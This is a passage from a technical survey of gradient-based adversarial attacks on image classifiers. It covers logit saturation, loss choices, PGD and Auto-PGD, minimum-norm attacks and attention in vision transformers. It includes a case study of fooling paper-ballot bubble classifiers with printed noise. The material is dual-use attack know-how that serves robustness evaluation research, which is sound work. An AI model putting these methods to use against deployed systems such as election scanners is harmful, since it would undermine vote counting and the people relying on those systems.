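| T-MIFPE | Cross-entropy of t*·z/Δ | None on the loss |

Adding the same number to every logit changes none of these losses. The margin loss is the untargeted version of Carlini and Wagner's objective, without the floor at zero. It is positive exactly when the network is wrong, so any input that maximizes it within the budget is an adversarial example if one exists, which is not guaranteed for cross-entropy.

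*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced the ratio because an extreme rescaling of the logits could still make the margin loss fail. For logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, with the first class correct, the ratio is −1/1.9, or about −0.53, and it stays the same if all three logits are ten times larger. For correctly classified inputs, it lies between −1 and 0. Because of the denominator, maximising the ratio favours inputs on which the runner-up's logit moves closer to the correct class's logit and further above the third-highest.

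The ratio is undefined for two classes because there is no third logit. If a targeted version used the same denominator and the target had the third-largest logit, the numerator and denominator would be equal in size and the loss would be −1 whatever the input. Croce and Hein therefore replace z₍₃₎ in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits, so the targeted ratio needs at least four classes.

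MIFPE ("Minimize the Impact of Floating-Point Errors") keeps cross-entropy but divides the logits by the gap between the two largest, so the top two are always 1 apart. With two classes, the factor is therefore always 0.27 until the attack succeeds. The attack treats this gap as a constant when it computes the gradient. The division fails if the top two logits are equal.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, looked for a better gap than 1. For correctly classified inputs, they rewrote the gradient as a sum over the gaps between neighbouring logits in the ranking. The first term contains ∇(z₍₂₎ − z₍₁₎), the direction an untargeted attack needs, multiplied by

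(t/Δ) × (1 − the largest probability after rescaling)

They assumed the largest rounding error the number format allows, about 2⁻²³ for 32-bit numbers, and chose t to make this product as large as possible relative to the error. They treated successful and unsuccessful attacks separately, with targeted and untargeted versions of each.

For two classes, this criterion gives t of about 1.28, which raises the product by less than 4% compared with t = 1. For ten classes, with the nine wrong ones equally strong, it gives about 2.1. Yu and colleagues report that the resulting loss, T-MIFPE, found more adversarial examples than the other four losses on three sets of small images. Rounding may not be the only reason, because their bound treats the error as fixed while part of the real error grows with t, and changing t also changes how the gradient weights the wrong classes.

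A second toy example shows why that weighting matters. Its input x again starts at 0 and can move between −1 and 1. The correct class has the logit 0, and the two wrong classes have the logits −3 + x and −4 − 5x. At x = −1, the second wrong class has the largest logit, so the attack could succeed there. But at the start the first wrong class has the larger logit of the two, so an attack that uses the margin loss increases x and ends at x = 1, where the input is still classified correctly.

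| Loss | Twelve-class toy | Three-class toy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Fails | Succeeds |
| Margin loss | Succeeds | Fails |
| Difference of logits ratio | Succeeds | Fails |
| MIFPE | Fails | Succeeds |

The margin and ratio losses fail because the search starts on the wrong side, so a different starting point or a targeted attack would help. In the twelve-class toy example, cross-entropy fails because its maximum is at an input that is still classified correctly. Rescaling to a gap of t, as T-MIFPE does, succeeds in both toy examples for any t from about 1.7 to 4.8. For real networks, a tester can't know such a range in advance, which is a reason to run attacks with more than one loss.

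*Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead replaces each logit with the cosine of the angle between the last layer's input and that class's weight vector. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so with two classes the factor can't fall below about 0.12. In practice the attack multiplies the cosines by a constant, and a large constant would lower this minimum. The cosines also leave out the lengths of the weight vectors and any bias terms, so the class with the largest cosine may not be the one the network predicts.

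### How much the loss changes a score

Croce and Hein showed how the scale of the logits affects an attack on a published CIFAR-10 defence. They ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images with a max-norm budget of 0.031, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and the attack had little effect. Simply rescaling the logits gave a much lower and more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

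They also compared three losses on 43 models trained to resist max-norm attacks. Auto-PGD, their version of PGD, adjusts its own step size.

| Loss | Average robust accuracy, best fixed-step PGD | Average robust accuracy, Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin loss | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Difference of logits ratio | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy lowered the average by four to five and a half points, while the better step rule lowered it by one or two. The margin and ratio losses had similar averages, but on individual models the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than the ratio loss and never more than 5 points better. For models trained against Euclidean perturbations, the choice of loss made little difference.

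Sometimes the logits need to be larger. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) tested GAIRAT, a defence that gives more weight to training images that PGD can push across the decision boundary in few steps. They multiplied the logits by 10 before computing the gradient and compared the results with the scores the original papers had reported.

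| Training method | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD | Robust accuracy, logits multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| "Friendly" adversarial training, which uses milder perturbations | 46.79% | 68.63% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |

The change made the attack stronger against GAIRAT and weaker against the other two, so GAIRAT's score fell from the highest to the lowest. One explanation is that GAIRAT keeps the logits close together, so cross-entropy spreads its weight over many wrong classes, as in the twelve-class toy example. Hitaj and colleagues say instead that scaling restored a lost gradient, which is less likely because multiplying the logits makes saturation worse. Running 200 smaller steps had barely reduced GAIRAT's score, which fits a misdirected gradient better than a search that stopped too early. Hitaj and colleagues tried factors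 from 0.01 to 100, and a tester who tried only factors below 1 would have missed the problem.

### High losses on correctly classified images

*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes images that the model still classifies correctly even though cross-entropy has risen. In its example, PGD reached a loss of 1.196 without changing the model's answer, while another attack on the same photograph succeeded with a loss of only 1.057.

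To count such cases, they attacked adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with PGD on cross-entropy and with a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. On one network, PGD failed on 190 images that the other attack fooled, and its failed attempts had a loss 0.105 higher on average than the other attack's successful ones. Liu and colleagues put the overall rate at 1.5% to 3% of images. On another network, however, PGD alone fooled 1.84% of the images, and the other attack alone fooled 1.57%.

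Their method, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), works in stages. The first stage only lowers the correct class's probability. In each later stage n, while the attack is still failing, it increases

(p_r − p_c) / (p_r − p₍ₙ₎)

where p_r is the strongest wrong class's probability and p₍ₙ₎ is the n-th largest of all the probabilities. A tiny constant keeps the denominator above zero. Increasing this ratio closes the gap to the correct class and pushes down the n-th class, which leaves more probability for the strongest wrong one. The formula changes after a success but still has the same two effects.

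The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 at a max-norm budget of 8/255. MART is a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified training images differently.

| Attack | Ordinary adversarial training | MART |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy | 56.55% | 48.47% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 56.28% | 53.70% |
| Auto-PGD | 57.28% | 49.37% |
| SDM | 58.79% | 54.43% |
| AutoAttack | 58.70% | 55.10% |

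Against MART, Carlini and Wagner's attack already achieves most of SDM's improvement over PGD. SDM's clearest benefit is its speed. On a large ImageNet transformer, it succeeded on 70.31% of images, compared with 70.52% for AutoAttack. Liu and colleagues report that SDM took 3.12 hours on a single GPU, while AutoAttack took 111.92.

SDM works with probabilities, whose derivatives are almost zero in a saturated network, so it still depends on the scale of the logits. Most of the tests used adversarially trained models, which tend to be less confident, so they provide little evidence of how well SDM would work against a distilled model. Liu and colleagues chose the number of stages and steps by trial and error, and warn that other models and datasets may need different values.

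### Election ballots

Saturation can also occur without any defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), Mahmood and colleagues found it in classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. They trained research models on greyscale images of 40 by 50 pixels. At the first step of PGD, the gradient was zero at every pixel for all 500 filled bubbles in a small convolutional network, and for all 500 filled and all 500 empty bubbles in the residual network ResNet-20.

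They traced the zeros to softmax by recomputing the last layer by hand for two similar-looking marks. One had logits of 49.218 and −48.582, so the wrong class's probability should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. That is below the range that 32-bit arithmetic stores at full precision, and it came out as zero. The other had logits of 18.516 and −18.059, and its wrong-class probability of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ was large enough to leave a gradient.

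With only two classes, the ratio loss is undefined, so they dropped its denominator, which leaves the margin loss. They then ran Auto-PGD with both losses at several max-norm budgets. At a budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace the whole image, so the true robust accuracy of any model that predicts both classes is zero.

| Model and training images | Loss | 4/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
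| Linear classifier, clear bubbles | Cross-entropy | 1.000 | 0.138 | 0 |
| Linear classifier, clear bubbles | Margin | 1.000 | 0.138 | 0 |
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles | Cross-entropy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles | Margin | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0 |
| ResNet-20, clear and ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 0.168 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| ResNet-20, clear and ambiguous marks | Margin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

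The linear classifier's gradient was never zero on clear bubbles, and its scores are the same for both losses, as the two-class formula predicts. ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles appears perfectly robust under cross-entropy even when the attacker can change everything. When it is also trained on ambiguous marks, its measured accuracy rises with the attack budget. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does.

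*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) continued this work with more realistic ambiguous marks. It considered a dishonest printer that adds faint noise to empty bubbles so that a classifier counts them as votes. Six election security experts judged how much noise a voter would fail to notice, and their most common answer for the max norm was 16/255. At that budget, ResNet-20's robust accuracy was 0 on the digital images and 1.000 on the printed and scanned ones.

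In the digital tests, cross-entropy reduced robust accuracy to zero at 255/255 on five of the six models for which Kamal and colleagues report this result. The exception was CaiT, an image transformer with 57 million parameters, trained on clear and ambiguous marks. Its robust accuracy stayed at 0.017 even after extensive tuning of the attack, but the margin loss reduced it to zero. With two classes, a signed step goes in the same direction under either loss, so rounding is the most likely cause of the difference. An error of this size is easy to see at 255/255, where the true robust accuracy must be zero, but at 16/255 a tester has no known value to compare with.

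## Taking many steps within a fixed limit

Even with a well-chosen loss, a one-step attack uses only the gradient at the original input. If the loss is curved, that gradient may point the wrong way before the step ends. An attack that takes shorter steps can recompute the gradient after each one and change direction.

### How one step can lower the loss

Let u and v be the changes to two input numbers, each between −1 and 1, and let

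loss = −u + v + 3uv

The derivative of the loss is −1 + 3v with respect to u and 1 + 3u with respect to v. At (0, 0) these are −1 and 1, so a full signed step moves to (−1, 1). A linear estimate from the gradient gives a rise of 2, but the loss falls from 0 to −1 because the term 3uv goes from 0 to −3. The highest loss in the square is 3, at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

In real networks, a single gradient step seems to fail less badly, at least at small budgets. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how one gradient step of Euclidean length 0.25 changed the margin between the correct class and its nearest rival. The step never raised the margin in any of 39,172 pairs of a network and a correctly classified photograph. In 2,741 pairs it lowered the margin by more than the gradient predicted, and in the rest it generally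 lowered it by less. Further steps therefore mostly make up the difference between the predicted drop and the actual one.

### The update and the projection

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a step and then returns to the allowed region. For the max norm and the Euclidean norm, the updates are

δ ← P(δ + α·sign(g))

δ ← P(δ + α·g/‖g‖₂)

Here g is the input gradient at the current point x + δ, α is the step size, and P is the projection, which replaces a perturbation outside the limit with the nearest one inside it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes the signed version as gradient descent on minus the loss, which explains why the method has "descent" in its name even though it increases the loss.

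| Norm | Projection | Result for δ = (0.05, −0.02) and ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Max norm | Cut every entry back to the range from −ε to ε | (0.03, −0.02) |
| Euclidean norm | If δ is longer than ε, multiply it by ε/‖δ‖₂ | (0.028, −0.011) |

Images must also stay in the valid pixel range. Under the max norm, the two limits together keep each pixel in the interval from the larger of 0 and x − ε to the smaller of 1 and x + ε. Clipping each pixel to this interval gives the exact projection.

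Under a Euclidean limit, rescaling a perturbation and then clipping the pixels may not give the nearest allowed perturbation. Suppose two pixels have values 0.9 and 0.5, the limit is 0.5 and a step has produced δ = (0.6, 0.8). Rescaling gives (0.3, 0.4), and clipping the first pixel at 1 leaves (0.1, 0.4), which has length 0.41. The nearest allowed perturbation is (0.1, 0.49), which has length 0.5. An attack that rescales and then clips is therefore slightly weaker than the limit allows, mainly on images with many very dark or very bright pixels.

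The timing of clipping can also matter. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) describes a max-norm attack on network models of the brain. The attack clips the image to the pixel range only after the last step, so the final image is valid, but some of the gradients used to produce it may come from images with impossible pixel values.

### Step sizes and starting points

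The two-number loss shows how much depends on the step size and the starting point. All the runs below use signed steps.

| Start | Step size | Path | Highest loss reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | (−1, 1), then back to (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5), then back to (0, 0) | 0.25 |
| (0, 0) | 0.1 | Ends up alternating between (−0.3, 0.3) and (−0.4, 0.4) | 0.33 |
| (0.2, 0.6) | 0.5 | (0.7, 1), then (1, 1) | 3 |

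Smaller steps help because the gradient changes less between one point and the next. But a search that starts at (0, 0) fails with any step size. The two derivatives have equal size and opposite signs there and at every other point where v = −u, so the search never leaves that line, where the highest loss is 1/3.

A random start almost always avoids the line. With steps of 0.5, seven-ninths of the starting points in the square lead to a corner with loss 3, and the rest lead to a cycle. With steps of 0.1, about 95% lead to such a corner. Three independent random starts with steps of 0.5 all fail to reach one about 1% of the time.

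The smaller the steps, the more of them the search needs to cross the region. From (0.2, 0.6), steps of 0.01 would take 80 moves to reach (1, 1), instead of two. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that, on network-security data, PGD with steps of 0.01 was weaker than a single full step. It caught up with the one-step attack and then overtook it as the step size rose to 0.05 and beyond. The paper attributes the problem to the way the data were normalised, but the small step size seems enough to explain it, since ten steps of 0.01 move an input number by at most 0.1, a third of a budget of 0.30. The paper recommends dividing the budget by the number of steps, but steps of that size reach the edge only if the gradient never changes sign, so a larger step is safer.

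A fixed signed step also cannot converge to a peak, because its size stays the same as the derivatives shrink. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) compared targeted attacks on ImageNet at equal total perturbation and found that the repeated signed attack needed the most iterations. The signed step is still a reasonable choice under a max-norm budget, where the sign gives the best first-order step, but this finding suggests starting with large steps to cover the region and shrinking them later.

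### Do random starts agree?

Mądry and colleagues tested how the starting point affects PGD on real networks. For each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget until the loss stopped rising. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. But the end points were about as far apart as two random points in the region, and the perturbations were nearly perpendicular to one another. Some perturbations had a negative dot product with the gradient at the original image, so a single step along that gradient would have moved away from those end points.

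From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD does, though they acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could exist. A network that resists PGD would then resist all such attacks. The many runs are weaker evidence than they seem because they all used the same update rule, and a weakness in that rule could explain their similar final losses. Auto-PGD later did somewhat better while still maximising cross-entropy, lowering robust accuracy on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from a reported 47.04% to 44.75%.

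### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that a tester only has to choose the number of steps. The first step size is 2ε, which under the max norm is enough to move every input number with a nonzero derivative to the edge of its range, wherever it started.

The attack then adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous move. If δₖ is the current perturbation and s is the result of an ordinary PGD step from it, the next perturbation is

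δₖ₊₁ = P(δₖ + 0.75·(s − δₖ) + 0.25·(δₖ − δₖ₋₁))

At set checkpoints, the attack decides whether to halve the step size. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the first phase explores for longest. The step size halves if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since then.

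After halving the step size, the search resumes from the point with the highest loss so far, because a smaller step is only useful near a good candidate. Halving at all eight checkpoints would reduce the step size from 2ε to ε/128. The gaps between checkpoints grow with the total number of steps, so the loss rises more slowly at first in a run of 1,000 steps than in a run of 100, but ends higher.

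Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with fixed-step PGD, which also used momentum, on four robust networks. They tried seven fixed step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε, for 1,000 steps each. The fixed-step runs levelled off at lower losses, and Auto-PGD reached the highest loss for every number of steps tested. In a comparison on 43 models, Auto-PGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the best of six PGD versions on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with the ratio loss. On most of the exceptions, a fixed step of 2ε worked best, and Croce and Hein took this as a sign of misleading gradients.

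This is good evidence that the rules are a sound default, though the average gain was only one or two points. The rules do not replace random starts. For example, if Auto-PGD started from (0, 0) on the two-number loss, it would stay on the line v = −u, because momentum and projection both keep it there.

### Stopping when the search goes in circles

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, used the repetition that a fixed step can cause to end attacks early. Without momentum or randomness, the current perturbation fully determines the next one. If a perturbation recurs exactly, the search will repeat the same points for ever. None of them fooled the network the first time, so the attack can stop. On the two-number loss, a perturbation recurs after two steps of 0.5 from (0, 0).

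A perturbation can plausibly repeat exactly, even for a photograph, because signed steps of a fixed size allow each entry of δ only a few values. With steps of ε/4 starting from zero, there are nine, from −ε to ε. Doldo and colleagues saw cycles only on the boundary of the allowed region, where the search often seemed to be moving toward a maximum just outside it. To save memory, they stored a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation instead of the full perturbation.

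They tested 12 robust models with up to 1,000 steps per image. Cycle detection did not change any model's robust accuracy. It cut the number of steps by more than 89% on eight models, by 42% to 46% on two, and by less than 2% on the other two, both trained on CIFAR-100.

Their second claim, that fixed-step PGD is often stronger than Auto-PGD, is harder to accept. They compared the two on seven CIFAR models with the cross-entropy loss, giving Auto-PGD 500 steps split over five random starts. Fixed-step PGD gave the lower robust accuracy on five of the seven, by up to 11.5 points. One of these was a well-known CIFAR-10 model that Carmon and others published in 2019:

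| Attack on the Carmon model, max-norm budget 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed-step PGD, as Doldo and colleagues measured it | 62.02% |
| Auto-PGD, as Doldo and colleagues measured it | 69.35% |
| Auto-PGD, as Croce and Hein measured it | 61.74% |

Croce and Hein's figure comes from a single run of 100 steps, so five runs should have given a similar or lower figure. The clean accuracy is 89.69% in both papers, so the model is probably the same. Something probably went wrong in the later Auto-PGD runs. With the earlier figure, Auto-PGD is the slightly stronger attack on this model.

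Doldo and colleagues' criticism of the original comparison is fairer. A fixed-step attack that detects a cycle can use its remaining steps for a new random start, which makes it a stronger baseline than the one Auto-PGD was compared with. In their tests, however, these extra starts lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points, which fits the clustering that Mądry and colleagues found.

### How many steps are enough

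Doldo and colleagues found that, for images on which PGD succeeded, the median number of steps it needed was two or three on every model. The PGD implementations in three popular attack libraries run every step without checking whether the attack has already succeeded, so adding this check saves a lot of time.

Ten steps are not always enough, despite these medians. Huang and colleagues studied 42 pretrained image encoders, networks that turn a photograph into a list of features for a simple classifier. They attacked each one with 10 steps and then with 200, using five starts at each of two step sizes. At a Euclidean budget of 0.25, the increase in steps cut the share of correctly classified images that ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, still got right from 60.1% to 8.4%. Another transformer, DINO ViT-S/16, lost only 2.0 points, but 17 of the 42 encoders lost at least 20.

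The ten-step score did not predict the later loss (rank correlation −0.006). A measure that Huang and colleagues call drift predicted it much better (0.811). Drift is the extra fall in the margin from taking ten steps instead of one, divided by the fall that the original gradient predicts. A large drift means that the search has already had to leave the original gradient's direction to make progress, so more steps may reduce the margin further. A tester with time to run 200 steps on only 11 encoders would have caught 11 of the 17 fragile ones by picking those with the largest drift, but five by picking those with the highest ten-step scores.

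The two studies are compatible if a tighter budget requires more steps. Huang and colleagues chose small budgets so that some images would survive the attack, and their max-norm check used 0.375/255, about a tenth of the 4/255 that Doldo and colleagues used on ImageNet. A crude search quickly succeeds when the budget is much larger than the distance to the decision boundary, because many perturbations work, but the search has to be precise when the budget barely exceeds that distance. A tester should therefore keep increasing the number of steps until the score stops falling. For the 42 encoders, 200 steps seem to have been enough to identify the fragile ones, since ranking the encoders by their losses after 500 steps gave almost the same order.

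### Estimating the distance to the boundary

A minimum-norm attack measures this distance directly by looking for the smallest perturbation that changes the class.

A first estimate needs only one gradient. Let m be the margin and ∇m its gradient with respect to the input. A small perturbation δ changes the margin by about ∇m·δ. Among all perturbations of size r, the largest fall this predicts is r times the dual norm of ∇m. The dual of the max norm is the sum of the absolute entries, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual. The margin reaches zero when this fall equals m, so

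estimated distance = m / (dual norm of ∇m)

The four-number classifier had logits 1.7 and 1.3, so its margin is 0.4, and the margin's gradient is (2, −2, 1, −1).

| Norm | Dual norm of the gradient | Estimated distance | Perturbation that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm | 6 | 0.4/6 = 0.067 | (−0.067, 0.067, −0.067, 0.067) |
| Euclidean norm | 3.16 | 0.4/3.16 = 0.126 | (−0.08, 0.08, −0.04, 0.04) |

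Both values are exact because this classifier is linear. With more classes, an attack estimates the distance to each wrong class and keeps the smallest. The smallest estimate may not belong to the class with the second-largest logit. For example, a margin of 0.6 with a dual norm of 12 gives a distance of 0.05, which is less than 0.067.

Huang and colleagues divide the same estimate by the budget to measure an image's slack. In the four-number example with a max-norm budget of 0.1, the slack is 0.67, and any value below 1 means a linear model fails. They also compared four robust encoders with ordinary versions of the same architectures. The robust encoders lost no more accuracy when the attack went from 10 to 200 steps, and their slack for the typical image was 4 to 39 budgets higher. Their boundaries seem to lie far outside the budget, so a longer search would find few additional adversarial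 examples.

On a curved function, the estimate can be far too high or far too low. The earlier network with hidden units ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) has the margin |x|, so at x = 0.1 the estimated distance is 0.1. But its margin never becomes negative, so no adversarial example exists at any distance.

### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, made the estimate into an attack by repeating it. At each step, DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current point, finds the nearest boundary of that linear model and moves there. For the Euclidean norm, the move against a wrong class with margin m is

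−m·∇m / ‖∇m‖₂²

and for the max norm it is −m·sign(∇m) divided by the sum of the absolute derivatives. DeepFool stops when the class changes. Because the steps often converge to a point exactly on the boundary, it multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to cross it.

DeepFool is greedy, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say it may miss the smallest perturbation. Suppose a network with one input has the margin 1 − x², and the search starts at x = 0.5. The margin there is 0.75 and its derivative is −1, so DeepFool moves by 0.75 to x = 1.25, where the class has changed. The boundary at x = 1 is only 0.5 from the starting point.

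In the DeepFool paper's experiments, the algorithm found slightly smaller Euclidean perturbations than the method of Szegedy and colleagues and was far faster, taking 1.1 seconds per image on one CIFAR-10 network compared with more than 50 seconds. Its perturbations on that network were also about five times smaller than those of the fast gradient sign method. This comparison is less fair because the fast gradient sign method is designed for the max norm and used a single step size large enough to fool 90% of the images.

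Each DeepFool step aims for the boundary nearest the current point, so the path can drift away from the original image. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reduces this drift by pulling each step slightly towards the original and by stepping back towards it after finding an adversarial example. On an MNIST model trained to resist max-norm attacks, a small pull gave better results than no pull for the same number of restarts. The random restarts begin half as far from the original as the best adversarial example found so far, so they explore the area where a closer one could be.

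### Paying for size with a penalty

Carlini and Wagner's attack, introduced earlier, minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant c times an objective f. In its Euclidean version, this sum is

‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ)

For the four-number classifier, let f be the margin, or zero if the margin is negative. Moving a distance s against the margin's gradient lowers the margin by 3.16s, so up to the boundary the attack minimizes s² + c·(0.4 − 3.16s), which is smallest at s = 1.58c. With c = 0.04, the search stops at s = 0.063, halfway to the boundary, and the attack fails. With c = 0.08, it reaches the boundary at s = 0.126. Larger values of c have the same minimum, but they make gradient descent put too much weight on lowering the margin and too little on keeping the change small.

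The attack therefore uses binary search to find the smallest c that works. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that for 70% of images, this choice gave a perturbation within 5% of the best over all values of c, and for 98% it was within 30%. When comparing objectives, Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps each, or up to 200,000 steps per image.

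The penalty also helps explain why the choice of f matters. An objective built from the target's softmax probability needed an average c of about a million, because its gradient is tiny near the original image. The gradient grows rapidly as the search moves away, so the same c becomes far too large. Logits change almost linearly along the path, so one value of c can work throughout.

Carlini and Wagner compared three ways to keep pixels between 0 and 1. Clipping after every step interferes with optimisers that use momentum, because it changes the pixel without updating the momentum. Clipping inside the objective f avoids this, but a pixel pushed well past the limit then has a zero derivative and may never return. They preferred the third method, which writes each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and searches over w, because any value of w gives a pixel within the range. With the best objectives,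 all three methods succeeded every time and gave perturbations of similar size.

### A search with a moving limit

A more recent approach keeps PGD's projection but changes the budget, or radius, during the search. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) adapts Auto-PGD this way. The attack sets its first radius from the margin-over-dual-norm estimate. After a success, it shrinks the radius towards the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation found, and after a failure it expands it. The step size changes in proportion to the radius, and both adjustments become smaller as the run goes on. At checkpoints, the attack halves the step size and returns to the best adversarial example.

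Such an attack returns a distance for every image, so one run gives robust accuracy at every budget. If five correctly classified images have distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08, robust accuracy is 80% at a budget of 4/255 and 40% at 8/255. Each distance is an upper bound on the true minimum distance, so a weak search overestimates robust accuracy across budgets.

The full curve shows changes in ranking that a table at one budget would miss, because two models' curves can cross. When Scionis and colleagues varied the Euclidean budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

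They also combined several minimum-norm attacks and compared the resulting curves with AutoAttack's on 13 models they had not used to design the combination. The reference was the smallest distance that any attack in their pool had found for each image. With 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, the combination came at least as close to this reference as AutoAttack did on 12 models under the Euclidean norm and on 10 under the max norm, where the differences were mostly a few tenths of a percentage point. The reference favours the combination because both come from the same pool of attacks. Scionis and colleagues also had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve by drawing straight lines between ten budgets. Their stronger result is that one run can produce the whole curve without a noticeable loss of accuracy.

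## How attention weights respond to a perturbation

Gradient-based attacks can miss a change whose effect appears only after a large step. Attention, the main component of transformer networks, makes such changes possible because its softmax can hide from the gradient one of the ways an input affects the output.

### Queries, keys and values

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or square patches of an image. A vision transformer typically cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a list of numbers. Attention layers then combine information from different tokens.

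For each token, the layer multiplies its list by three learned matrices to produce a query q, a key k and a value v. The query of token i and the key of token j give a score:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d

Here d is the number of entries in a key. Dot products tend to grow with d, and dividing by √d keeps them from saturating the softmax at the start of training. Softmax turns each query's scores into attention weights. The output for token i is the average of all the values under these weights:

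oᵢ = pᵢ₁v₁ + pᵢ₂v₂ + … + pᵢₙvₙ

One set of three matrices is called a head, and a layer runs several heads in parallel. Many vision transformers also have a class token, which does not correspond to any patch and collects the information the network uses to classify the image.

Suppose queries, keys and values are single numbers. A query of 2 and keys of 2 and 0 give scores of 4 and 0, so the attention weights are 0.982 and 0.018. If the values are 0 and 1, the output is 0.018.

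### Two routes to the output

The output is a sum of products, so the product rule splits its derivative into two parts. For one query,

change in o = the sum of pⱼ·(change in vⱼ) + the sum of vⱼ·(change in pⱼ)

The first part is the value route, in which the values change and the attention weights stay fixed. The second is the score route, in which the input changes the queries or keys, which change the scores and then the weights.

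The score route passes through the softmax Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the weights with respect to the scores:

diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here diag(p) has the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ppᵀ has pᵢpⱼ in row i and column j. For weights of 0.982 and 0.018, every entry of the Jacobian is 0.018 or −0.018. Multiplying by the values gives the slope of the output in each score:

∂o/∂sⱼ = pⱼ(vⱼ − o)

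A small change to a score therefore has little effect if its key has almost no weight. In the example, the slope of the output with respect to the second score is 0.018 × (1 − 0.018), or about 0.018. Moving the second key from 0 to 4 raises that score by 8. A linear estimate from this slope gives a rise of 0.14 in the output, but the actual rise is 0.96 because the two weights swap.

The logarithm in cross-entropy cancels such a small factor in the output softmax. An attention layer has no logarithm after its softmax, so the small factor stays in the gradient whichever loss the attacker uses.

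### What an ordinary attack neglects

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, compared the two routes in pretrained vision transformers. They divided the score route's part of the derivative by the value route's part, entry by entry, and took the median over tokens and heads. In the first six layers of five classifiers, the median was between 0.027 and 0.066, so the score route was typically about 20 times weaker. An attack on the cross-entropy loss therefore treats the attention weights almost as constants. However, they used only one natural image, and because they reported a median, the score route may still be strong in a few entries.

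A toy example shows how the stronger route can send an attack in the wrong direction. Suppose one input number u, between −1 and 1, changes the first value to −0.3u and the second key to 4u, with everything else as before. An attacker trying to raise the output starts at u = 0, where the value route has a slope of −0.29 and the score route a slope of 0.14. The attack therefore lowers u and ends at u = −1 with an output of 0.30, whereas u = 1 would give 0.98. With small steps, a random start above about 0.09 would reach u = 1, but a real network has thousands of scores, and a random start is less likely to put the important ones on the right side.

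Lovisotto and colleagues also asked how easily a single token could capture the attention of all the others. In a simplified layer, every entry of every token had mean μ and variance 1, the key matrix multiplied tokens by w, and the query matrix multiplied them by −w. The attacker could change only the first token, by at most ε per entry. Lowering every entry by ε raises the first key's score with a typical query by about

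ε·w²·μ·√d

The many small changes add up, as they do in a linear classifier with many inputs. With w and μ equal to 1, d = 768 and ε = 0.36, the score rises by about 10. If 196 keys began with equal scores, this rise would give the first key 99% of the attention. The mean matters because it separates queries and keys into two distant clusters, and a key that moves towards the queries' cluster becomes the best match for nearly every query.

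Trained networks seem to meet these conditions. The product of the query and key matrices takes the place of w². Its largest singular value, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, was 0.80 in the first layer of a randomly initialised base-size transformer. After training, it was 61 in ViT-B and 175 in DeiT-B, which has the same design but was trained differently.

### A loss on the scores

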